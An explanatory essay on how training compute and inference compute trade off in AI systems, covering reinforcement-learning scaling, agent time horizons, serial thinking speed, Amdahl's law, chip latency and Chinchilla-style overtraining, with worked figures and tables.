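On MATH, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers, so the 28-point gain came with about 30 times the compute per answer. Epoch AI researchers had earlier attributed about half the gain to longer chains by comparing the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking mode was off. But even in that mode, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the base model. Ord's method corrects for this, but it covers only one pair of models from one company, and a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%. Ord found that using S-shaped curves changed the AIME figures, but longer chains still accounted for most of the gain.

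The 28-point gain needed both training and inference compute, so the percentages reflect a choice about how to divide the credit. The base model could not have gained those points by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use that length. Suppose that a model's score rises with the logarithm of its chain length up to some longest useful length and then stays flat. In Ord's MATH example, reinforcement learning raised the whole line by six points and moved the start of the flat part about 1.5 OOMs further out. More inference compute then moved the model along the line, at about 19 points per OOM.

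Training and inference compute are therefore complements as well as substitutes. Within the span, a developer can use less of one by using more of the other, but the right kind of training also lengthens the span. Consistent with this, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks with increasingly large token budgets and found that newer models kept improving where older ones gained little. This can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, since the newer models also differed in other ways.

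### How well reinforcement learning scales

Ord later used the o1 charts to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning. Performance rises about half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute, so an equal gain takes twice as many OOMs. To match a hundredfold increase in inference compute, a developer would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If this result can be combined with the AlphaCode rate from the previous section, 1.5 OOMs of inference for one OOM of training, then one OOM of pre-training would equal three OOMs of reinforcement learning, but the systems are so different that combining the rates may not be valid.

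Reinforcement learning nevertheless improved models at first for little extra compute, because developers used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, using ten times more raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains from small increases in total compute were nearly over and that further progress would depend more on inference, which someone has to pay for at every use.

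Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but finds the evidence for the factor of 10,000 weak. The estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on unnumbered axes, and small differences in the reading change it a lot. If the accuracies are exactly 20% to 80% and 33% to 66%, the factor is about 4,000. Ord found the estimate broadly consistent with later OpenAI models, but those models also came from a single company and an early period, when reinforcement learning was a small part of OpenAI's costs and the company had little reason to economise on it. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments that Epoch AI cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

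Another objection is that the slopes apply only where reinforcement learning and inference compute can both raise a score. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. The exchange rate for these tasks is infinite, which seems to be the strongest reason for developers to continue with reinforcement learning even if Ord's slope is right. Ord's point about the bill still holds, since the new tasks usually take many tokens each time.

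### Where more thinking stops helping

Longer thinking can't supply a fact that the model lacks. In OpenAI's breakdown of GPQA results by subject, GPT-4o scored 60% in physics and 62% in biology, while o1 scored 93% in physics but only 69% in biology. Physics questions tend to need long derivations, while biology questions depend more on recall. That would explain the difference, although GPQA has few biology questions, which makes the biology scores less precise. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model had the same trouble with factual knowledge.

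Weak feedback also makes performance plateau. On HealthBench, where graders compare answers to medical questions with criteria written by doctors, every model in AISI's *More compute, more capability* stopped improving within the token budget that evaluations usually allow. AISI found larger gains in programming and cybersecurity, where a model can run its code or test an attack and see whether it worked.

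Mistakes also accumulate over longer problems. In the experiments by Laber and colleagues, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem length, as in a 50-step task where any mistake causes failure. For addition, the fitted chance falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 26 additional numbers in the smallest model and every 364 in the largest. If it starts near 100% and falls towards zero, the small model adds 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the large one 76%. With a perfect verifier, the small model could still reach a correct answer with slightly less compute than the large one, by making about 44 attempts. At 200 numbers, it would need nearly 2,000 attempts and about 24 times as much compute as the large model. So inference compute can substitute well for a larger model at one problem length and very poorly at twice that length.

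In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied the kinds of mistakes models make when they reason for a long time. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias (picking the same wrong option every time) and variance (picking different options). On science questions, software tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter answers to the same question.

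Longer answers to a question were about as accurate as shorter ones, and models did better overall when the researchers gave them a larger thinking budget. But the mistakes in longer answers were more scattered, and parallel attempts can remove scattered mistakes. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Combining several long chains can therefore reduce errors on an exam question. The method is harder to use when the model acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a database or sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

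Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and its behaviour can deteriorate before the window is full. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with several shorter, independent attempts using the same total. The long sessions improved faster at first but later fell behind. Restarting an agent with its old conversation may not help, because the agent resumes from the point where it had decided to stop.

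### Agents that work for hours

An agent is a model that acts through software tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model decides what to do next. The output often works as a verifier during the task, since the model can try something else when a test fails. Agents can therefore use far more tokens than a model that only thinks.

The usual measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the 80% horizon of the best models was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AI also seems to progress faster at the larger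 budget, where the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper for models released over the year before the study.

Agents can solve some tasks only with a very large token budget. About 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks required between 10 and 50 million tokens. No model used less than 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens on this task and judged that they would probably still improve with more.

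*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compares models from April 2025 to April 2026 on seven benchmarks. The researchers allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on most benchmarks, let the models submit up to 999 answers, and summarized older parts of the text whenever its length passed 130,000 tokens. Scores in advanced mathematics, command-line work and expert knowledge kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models generally gained more. In one condition, the models were told after each submission whether it was correct, which few users could do. This feedback mattered most for expert questions and software repair, so the curves for those tasks with feedback show what is possible with a good verifier. Separate parallel attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least where the agent had to build up work in a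 persistent environment.

These budgets raise the question of whether agents are becoming less economical. Ord asked whether the cost of the best agents' work was growing faster than the length of the tasks they could do, which would make them less competitive with human workers. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons for rising costs. Agents take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. The reply argues that only the second eventually makes agents uneconomical. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came without this kind of increase. The graphs in the reply use invented data.

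Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed grew as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore took five to ten times as many tokens, so the tokens per hour of human work stayed level or fell. This supports Redwood Research's view, although it counts only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task. Reliable success takes more tokens. Raising the 80% horizon from two hours to 14 took a token limit 20 times as high, or nearly three times as many tokens per hour of human work. This overstates the increase in tokens used, because many runs finish before they reach the limit. METR (2026) expects both patterns to appear together on most current tasks, with agents' scores flattening sooner than people's as spending rises.

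*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 tasks that involved making AI software run more efficiently. The agents could submit their work repeatedly and see how it scored on hidden tests. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half of the time. In 51 runs, a new best came after at least a quarter of the time had passed without progress, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that an agent has reached its limit. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 used its 24 hours to develop a way of compressing a video model's working memory about 20-fold, compared with about sevenfold for the best human design.

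Late improvements can be small, however. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that tried to improve another language model by training it further. On a test of short programs, they gained 52 points in the first half of their token budget and 10 in the second. This is close to what logarithmic returns predict, though it looks like a plateau. Doubling a budget adds only 0.3 OOMs, so if a score rises steadily over two OOMs, the second half of the tokens brings 15% of the gain, compared with 16% here. The agents faced a more serious limit on the harder mathematics tasks, where they used their extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, which didn't help when the task called for a different one.

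The evidence on whether to use one long run or several short ones is mixed. In *Infrathon*, a single long run beat several shorter ones with the same total compute in nine of 12 comparisons, whereas shorter runs did better in the very long coding sessions. The frequent scores from hidden tests in *Infrathon* may explain the difference, because they gave the agents something reliable to build on and a reason to revert changes that made things worse.

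Teams of agents can combine the two. Each agent keeps its own shorter text and passes on only the results the others need, as the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem did. *Stateless Language Agents* points out that comparisons with single agents have to count tokens instead of hours, since a team uses more inference compute in the same time. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) divides the work among a manager that plans, an executor that acts and an auditor that checks. This raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's scores on long computer tasks without further training. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. The team helped most when the difficulty was completing many steps reliably, and less when a single step was too hard for the model.

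## Why faster sequential thinking widens the exchange

A model that makes up for less training by thinking longer needs more time as well as more compute, because the steps in a chain of thought must happen one after another. If a problem originally took a month, solving it with a hundred times as many steps would take more than eight years, which is too late for almost any purpose. A system that thinks faster can complete more steps in the time available, so it can replace more training compute with inference compute.

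### Thinking against a deadline

Suppose a well-trained system solves a problem in L steps, and a less trained one needs more. A system that takes v steps a second has time for vT steps in T seconds, so it can lengthen its thinking by at most log₁₀(vT/L) orders of magnitude.

If a problem needs a month of thought at human speed and the answer is due in a year, a system that thinks at human speed can extend its thinking 12-fold, or by 1.1 OOMs. One that thinks a hundred times as fast can extend it 1,200-fold, or by 3.1 OOMs. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gives an illustrative exchange in which 100 times the thinking time makes up for a training run ten times smaller. At that rate, the slower system could make up for about 0.5 OOMs less training compute and the faster one for about 1.5, provided the tradeoff extends that far. Speed doesn't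 move the point where extra thinking stops helping, so a faster system only reaches it sooner.

Chess programs faced this problem in 1997. According to a comment on the essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, programs on ordinary computers could then play as well as the best humans, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, needed a supercomputer to fit enough thinking into a tournament game. Much of Deep Blue's speed came from examining many positions at once, so the example shows the effect of a deadline better than the effect of serial speed alone.

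*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a published review of a draft of Davidson's report, makes the argument about serial speed in a parenthesis. The unnamed reviewer suggests that faster serial processing gives artificial networks a "greater ability to take advantage of the training v. runtime compute tradeoff". This is one of three possible reasons the reviewer gives why such networks might need far fewer connections than the brain. The others are that they have less noise and that they learn by backpropagation.

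The reviewer wouldn't have been surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. That would have put the models of the time within one OOM of the necessary size. The review gives no calculation for this, and serial speed could explain only part of the reduction. By the 6ND rule, a network with 1% of the parameters takes 1% of the compute to train on the same data. At Davidson's illustrative rate, replacing those two OOMs of training takes four OOMs of extra thinking. A hundredfold speed advantage provides time for two of those four, and in the reviewer's own mathematical model the exchange stopped at about three. Less noise or better learning would have to account for the rest.

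### How fast people and models think

Nobody can count the tokens in a person's thoughts, so any comparison requires an assumption. Suppose a person thinks at one token a second, roughly the speed of a fast typist, for eight hours a day. That comes to about 600,000 tokens in a month of 21 working days. A model running at 100 tokens a second produces that many in 1.7 hours. In a week it produces a hundred times as many, which would take the person over eight years.

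Leading models now run at about that speed, and some services are much faster. All the speeds in the table except 750 tokens a second come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which measures how fast models produce text. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives 750 as the maximum speed of a service then open to a small group of customers.

| Thinker | Tokens per second | Time for one month of human thought | Time for 100 months of human thought |
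|---|---|---|---|
| Person working eight-hour days | 1 | 1 month | 8.3 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 2.5 hours | 10 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 1.8 hours | 7 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 139 | 1.2 hours | 5 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | 750 | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 6 minutes | 11 hours |

OpenAI has since added a fast mode for a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that this mode generates tokens up to eight times as fast as Astra's standard mode. If the 67 tokens a second in the table is the standard speed, the fast mode reaches about 540. Among the very fastest models, Celeris-1 has no intelligence score on the leaderboard, and the fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, gets 14, compared with 60 for the leader.

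Some models already do thinking that would take a person days for a single answer. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 took 627 seconds to start its answer at the highest thinking setting and 11 seconds at the lowest. If it spent nearly all of those 627 seconds thinking, and thought as fast as it writes, it produced about 59,000 tokens. The person in the table would need two working days to produce that many.

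The times in the table combine two advantages. A model at 100 tokens a second thinks 100 times as fast as the person, and because it works day and night, it has about 4.3 times as many working hours in a month. Together, these make it about 430 times as fast in calendar time. Speed contributes far more than the lack of rest, since a system that never slept but thought at one token a second would still need 23 months for the 100 months of thought. Davidson also separates the two advantages: AI systems as capable as human professionals would need no sleep or leisure, and they might also think much faster.

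Lifespan is a third difference, though it matters less than one might expect. A career of 80,000 working hours comes to 288 million tokens at human speed, which Opus 5.5 would produce in about 35 days. A system that could run for centuries would have an advantage on projects that outlast a person, but this doesn't help anyone who needs an answer by a deadline. It may not help developers much either, because if they left a model thinking about a problem for several years, a better model would probably come out in the meantime, start from scratch and finish first.

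The weak point of this comparison is the assumption that a token of human thought is worth a token from a model. People speak at two or three tokens a second, and using that rate would cut the advantage by a factor of two or three. Each human token may also involve much more computation. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that a leading language model of the time used 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token. At one token a second, the brain would use 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation per token as the model. The essay concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

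In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. An expert thinking at one token a second would produce about 50,000 tokens in that time, a thousandth of the model's limit. If a model wrote all 50 million tokens in sequence at 94 a second, it would take six days and finish well after the expert. The limit overstates how much models write, because many runs end early and an agent's token count can include text it reads, which it processes much faster. Still, a model at the edge of its ability may have little speed advantage left, because it uses its speed to make up for weaker thinking. On tasks well within its ability, it is still far faster than a person.

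### Why copies can't fully replace speed

A developer can also get more thinking done in a given time by running more copies of a model. A hundred copies at 100 tokens a second produce as many tokens as one copy at 10,000, but they are equally useful only if the work can be divided among them.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If workers can share a fraction f of the work evenly, and the rest has to happen in order, then n workers finish faster than one by a factor of

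1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

When 90% of the work can be split, ten copies are 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies are 9.2 times as fast and 1,000 copies are 9.9 times as fast. The speedup never exceeds ten times, because extra copies don't shorten the tenth that can't be split. Faster thinking shortens that tenth too. If a project takes 100 months of human thinking and 90% of it can be split, any number of people would still need at least ten months. One model at 100 tokens a second needs a week, and many copies at that speed could finish in about 17 hours.

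If a step has ten plausible outcomes, ten copies can each assume a different one and start on the next step without waiting for the result. But looking two steps ahead takes 100 copies and three steps takes 1,000, so this quickly becomes impractical.

Even Amdahl's law is optimistic about copies, since it assumes that workers never duplicate one another's efforts and need no time to coordinate. Davidson's model of AI progress includes a "parallelisation penalty" for research, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. In Open Philanthropy's version of the analysis, only two parameters influenced the length of takeoff more than this penalty.

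Some large projects do divide well. A single copy at 100 tokens a second would have taken almost two years to write the six billion tokens of the Fermat proof, 63 times as long as the team's 11 days. If one copy would have needed as many tokens as the team, Amdahl's law implies that at least 98% of the work was divisible. The agents could divide the work because they had a published proof to follow. A research problem is harder to divide if nobody can choose the second question until someone has answered the first. Serial speed is most valuable for such problems.

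### What limits the speed of one copy

A language model runs its layers in order, so the time per token is the time per layer times the number of layers, plus some overhead.

A chip usually spends most of its time on a layer fetching the layer's parameters from memory, which it has to do before it can multiply by them. A model the size of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model occupies about 64 billion bytes if each parameter takes two. A chip that reads eight trillion bytes a second needs eight milliseconds to fetch all of them, which limits it to about 124 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token would take only 0.06 milliseconds on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Operators use the idle time to serve many users at once. The chip fetches each layer's parameters once and applies them to one token for each user, which greatly increases total output without making any single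 answer faster.

To speed up one answer, an operator can spread each layer over several chips, so that each chip has less data to fetch. But the chips must exchange results before the next layer can start. If a model has 60 layers, with two exchanges per layer that take ten microseconds each, the exchanges add 1.2 milliseconds per token, however many chips there are.

| Chips | Fetching parameters | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
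|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 ms | none | 124 |
| 8 | 1.0 ms | 1.2 ms | 450 |
| 64 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 ms | 750 |

In this simplified example, 64 chips are only six times as fast as one, so each token takes over ten times as much chip time unless the operator serves more users at once. Er (2026) notes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that larger models are slower because they have more to compute and more data to move. Er works for Cerebras, whose chips produce the 750 tokens a second in OpenAI's preview. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, so more of the data stays close to the circuits that use it.

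Better software can also speed up sequential thinking. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model can do this because it reads existing text in parallel, even though it writes one token at a time. If the guesses are right, several tokens take little longer than one. A developer can also use a smaller model or one with fewer layers, but that usually lowers the quality of each step. A smaller model may then need more steps, but it takes each one faster, which gives it a partial advantage in the exchange.

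None of these delays has much to do with a processor's clock speed, so clock speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. People often compare it with the speed of the brain, where synapses typically fire between one and 100 times a second. The clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, so the comparison wrongly makes AI at least ten million times as fast. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains the error using Nvidia's A100 chip. Even reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The shortest possible matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. If a model has 100 layers and each needs two multiplications in a row, a token takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, which gives 50 tokens a second.

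The figure of 50 tokens a second depends on using the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second but wastes a great deal of capacity. OpenAI's fast modes lie between these two speeds, and Celeris-1 is above both. It is uncertain how much faster chips could get. In the comments on the essay, an engineer who works on inference chips estimated that hardware with a separate multiplier for every parameter could run a network about a million times as fast as the brain. Another commenter objected that the time signals take to cross so much silicon could limit a single chip of that size to about 300 times the speed the engineer assumed for the brain. The engineer replied that designers could use many smaller chips, but still expected slower, shared hardware to be the better investment.

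Buyers already pay extra for speed. The software developer Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $150 per million output tokens at launch, compared with $25 at normal speed. At those prices, the output for 100 months of human thought costs about $9,000 in fast mode and $1,500 at the normal rate. OpenAI's priority service for GPT-5.5 costs 2.5 times the standard rate. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* cautions that priority service differs from a fast mode, but says charging more for faster tokens is increasingly important to AI companies.

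At six times the price, the same budget buys a sixth as many tokens, or 0.8 OOMs less thinking. Fast serving therefore extends the exchange only for users who would otherwise run out of time. Someone with a small budget and no deadline gets more thinking from the slow service.

### Whether a weaker thinker gets stuck

All of this assumes that more thinking keeps helping, and everyday experience gives some reason to doubt that. If one person solves a difficult problem in a month and another has failed at it for 20 years, few people would expect the second to succeed with another 20. The second person seems to lack something other than time. A weaker AI system might get stuck in the same way, and extra speed would then be of little use.

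But the step from 20 years to 40 is a poor test, because doubling the time adds only 0.3 OOMs of thinking. The 20 years of failure are more informative, because they are 240 times as long as the first person's month, and those extra 2.4 OOMs of thinking didn't make up for the difference in ability. Testing two more OOMs would require following the second person for 2,000 years.

Human experience covers only part of the curve, though more of it than some people think. An 80,000-hour career spent on one problem is 40,000 times as long as two hours of thought, a difference of 4.6 OOMs. One commenter in an online debate about this objection put the difference at under three OOMs. Epoch AI found a range of only one or two OOMs for most single techniques, so human plateaus could be relevant to the range in which developers trade compute today.

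There is little evidence about very long periods of thinking, though. Very few people spend a career on one problem, and those who do tend to be unusually able, so we rarely see what a weaker thinker could achieve with that much persistence. People also tire, forget and lose interest, which makes it hard to tell whether they have run out of ideas or only lost motivation. Models have their own problems with very long work, such as a limited context window. A model may also fail at a problem that a person solves, even though the model knows far more facts, which would suggest that it lacks something other than knowledge.

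The history of science offers a more hopeful comparison. Generations of researchers have solved problems that no individual could have solved in a lifetime, by dividing them into smaller ones and recording the results for others to build on. A model that can do this may keep making progress long after a single line of thought would have stalled. But scientists also had new instruments, new experiments and many different minds, so their success doesn't show that one weaker thinker would solve the same problems with enough time. Progress is still most likely to plateau on problems that are hard because nobody can see how to divide them.

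Researchers can test this directly with models. Twenty years of human thought at one token a second is about 145 million tokens, which Opus 5.5 could write in 18 days. So far, performance has plateaued early on tasks that depend on missing facts or weak feedback, but kept improving on many tasks with good feedback. The plateau objection therefore seems right only for some problems. Where it is right, plateaus limit how much training a developer can replace with inference, but a fast model may still solve the problems within its reach sooner than a person would.

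### Waiting for experiments and people

Thinking is only part of most work, and a faster model doesn't speed up the rest. Amdahl's law applies here too, with waiting time as the part that can't be shortened. If a month-long project includes ten days of waiting for laboratory results, even infinitely fast thinking leaves those ten days, so the project can go at most three times as fast.

The same thing happens on a small scale when an agent writes code and tests it. Suppose the agent writes 500 tokens and then waits ten seconds for the tests to run. At 67 tokens a second, each round takes 17.5 seconds. If the agent generates tokens eight times as fast, each round takes about 11 seconds, so the agent works only 1.6 times as fast overall. Harris accordingly describes the benefit of the faster Astra mode as less time spent generating responses between tool calls.

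OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and it expects the faster mode to allow several rounds in a working day. That can happen only if the model's thinking takes up more of the time than running the experiments, and AI research involves a good deal of both.

People also add delay. When OpenAI's engineers use the fast mode to investigate a system failure, they still decide what to do and when to deploy a fix. Checking the model's reasoning can take longer than producing it, so a company that requires a person to read everything gives up most of the speed it paid for. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about three hours to read the 59,000 tokens that Opus 5.5 may write in ten minutes.

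More thinking can reduce the waiting somewhat. A model can look for an answer in existing data, simulate an experiment before anyone runs it, or choose the one test that best separates two explanations. It can also prepare for each possible result while the test runs. How much this helps depends on the field. In formal mathematics, a proof checker supplies the feedback, so a faster thinker keeps most of its advantage. In a drug trial, the patients take months to respond no matter how well the model plans the study.

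## How much can be exchanged, and how developers divide their compute

In the examples so far, extra inference has made up for missing training. Companies with many users usually want to use more compute for training and less for inference instead, because they pay for the extra training once and save on every answer. The most common way to do this is to overtrain a small model.

### Training a smaller model for longer

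A model's loss is a number for how badly it predicts the next token on average. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of more than 400 models with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Because the terms add up, a smaller model can reach the same loss if more text lowers the third term by as much as the smaller size raises the second.

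The formula also gives the model that needs the least training compute to reach a given loss. Removing 1% of the parameters and adding 1% more text leaves training compute, 6ND, almost unchanged. This raises the second term, A/N^a, by about a% and lowers the third, B/D^b, by about b%. If the third term falls by a larger amount than the second rises, the swap lowers the loss. If it falls by a smaller amount, the reverse swap does. The loss is lowest when the two changes cancel, so aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. They built a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that this advice holds under various changes to the original analysis.

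Chinchilla's published constants were less reliable than its advice on how to balance model size and training data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and its constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The new constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658) imply about 20, in line with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

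With these values, Chinchilla's second term is 0.0815 and its third is 0.0752. In a model a third of the size, the second term is 3^0.3478 ≈ 1.47 times as large, or 0.1194. To keep the loss the same, the third term has to fall by about half, to 0.0373, which takes 6.8 times as much text. Training a third of the parameters on 6.8 times the text takes 6.8/3 ≈ 2.3 times the compute. The table repeats this calculation for other sizes. The last column gives the exchange rate at each size, in OOMs of extra training for each further OOM of inference saved.

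| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, new constants | Training compute, original constants | Exchange rate, new constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 23 billion | 9.5 trillion | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 20 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

The first reduction in size takes little extra training compute, because Chinchilla is close to the size that minimizes training compute for its loss, and compute changes little around a minimum. After that, the extra compute rises quickly. At about 6.5 times smaller than Chinchilla, the model-size term alone equals Chinchilla's model-size and data terms combined, so no amount of text is enough to match Chinchilla's loss. The original constants put that limit at about 18 times smaller and made a fivefold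 reduction appear to need little extra compute. A small error in the fit can therefore make an exchange look attractive when it would take a very large amount of training compute.

A smaller model reduces total compute only if people use it enough. The 23-billion-parameter model needs about 7.5 × 10²³ more FLOP to train than Chinchilla but saves 9.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so it breaks even after 8 trillion tokens. At OpenAI's reported traffic in early 2024, 100 billion tokens a day, that takes 80 days. Going from 23 billion parameters to 17.5 billion breaks even only after another 150 trillion tokens, or about four years of the same traffic. Going from 17.5 billion to 14 billion takes 1,200 trillion tokens.

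In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) generalised this calculation by minimising the sum of training and lifetime inference compute at a fixed loss. They used the original constants, so their exact sizes may be off. For a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice they found was a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which uses 28% less compute in total. When a model serves far fewer tokens than it was trained on, their method gives nearly the same answer as Chinchilla's.

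The formula was fitted to models trained on no more than about 100 tokens per parameter, and the 14-billion-parameter model in the table would need nearly 10,000. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to see what happens at such ratios. The loss of their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones were still improving at the highest ratios tested. They took this as evidence against a critical size below which a model can't match a Chinchilla-style one. This is weak evidence, though, because a small model's loss can keep falling without ever getting as low as the Chinchilla-style model's. They also found that a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimates how much more text helps at extreme ones, so the compute figures in the lower rows of the table are probably too low.

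Developers have moved a long way in this direction anyway. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models' parameter counts with the counts that would have minimised training compute. The ratio of the actual count to the compute-minimising count has fallen by about 42% a year, halving roughly every 15 months.

### Removing parameters and copying larger models

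Pruning makes a model smaller after training. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer zeroes out the 20% of parameters closest to zero, returns the others to their starting values and trains again. After about ten rounds, a tenth of the parameters remain. Each round takes less compute than the last because there are fewer parameters to train, and the whole process takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. It cuts inference compute tenfold if the chips can skip the zeros.

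That is a better rate than overtraining offers. But the data came from image models, and the largest may have had too many parameters for their training set. Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect larger language models to become easier to prune in the same way.

A developer who already has a larger model can distill it into a small one using only the compute needed to generate the larger model's outputs and train the small model on them. If the developer has to build the larger model for this purpose, the compute used to train it counts too, and distillation may no longer save any compute.

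### The first estimates across techniques

Villalobos and Atkinson made the first systematic attempt to measure all these techniques on the same scale. The table gives the largest span they found for each technique. Each span ends where the exchange rate reaches six to one.

| Technique | Span in training compute (OOMs) | Span in inference compute (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of parameters and text | 1.2 | 0.7 |
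| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, few answers checked | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, every answer checked | 3 | 6 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

The estimate in the first row uses the original Chinchilla constants. With the new constants and the same six-to-one limit, the span from Chinchilla is about 0.65 OOMs of inference for one OOM of training, so the estimate is still roughly right. The row for sampling with every answer checked is their much less certain extrapolation from AlphaCode.

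From these results, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that one to two OOMs of extra inference can replace about one OOM of training on most language tasks, unless the task depends on specific facts or a narrow skill such as rhyming. If a task involves reasoning in steps or splits into easier parts, they estimated that two to three OOMs of inference can replace about two of training. Where solutions are easy to check and failures do no harm, as in formal proofs and some programming, five to six OOMs of inference can replace three to four of training. They also estimated that one to two OOMs of extra training can save at least one OOM of inference on most tasks.

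The figure for reasoning tasks rests on the least data. Users of the 2023 models either asked for chain of thought or didn't, so there was no curve to fit. Reasoning models have since provided some evidence. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that they gained as much on three science and mathematics benchmarks as an ordinary model would have gained from a tenfold increase in training compute. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model's longest chains on MATH were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers. If both figures held for the same model, about 1.5 OOMs of inference compute would have replaced one OOM of training compute, although part of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

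A developer can combine techniques, but the total saving may be less than the sum of the separate savings. In Hex, changing the size of the network and using tree search together gave a span close to the sum of their separate spans. They hardly interfere because one changes how much compute each evaluation uses and the other changes how many evaluations the player makes. But overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so if a model has already packed its knowledge into as few parameters as possible, there is little left to prune. Similarly, tree search and repeated sampling both query the model many times, and a thorough search may already have found most of what further samples would find.

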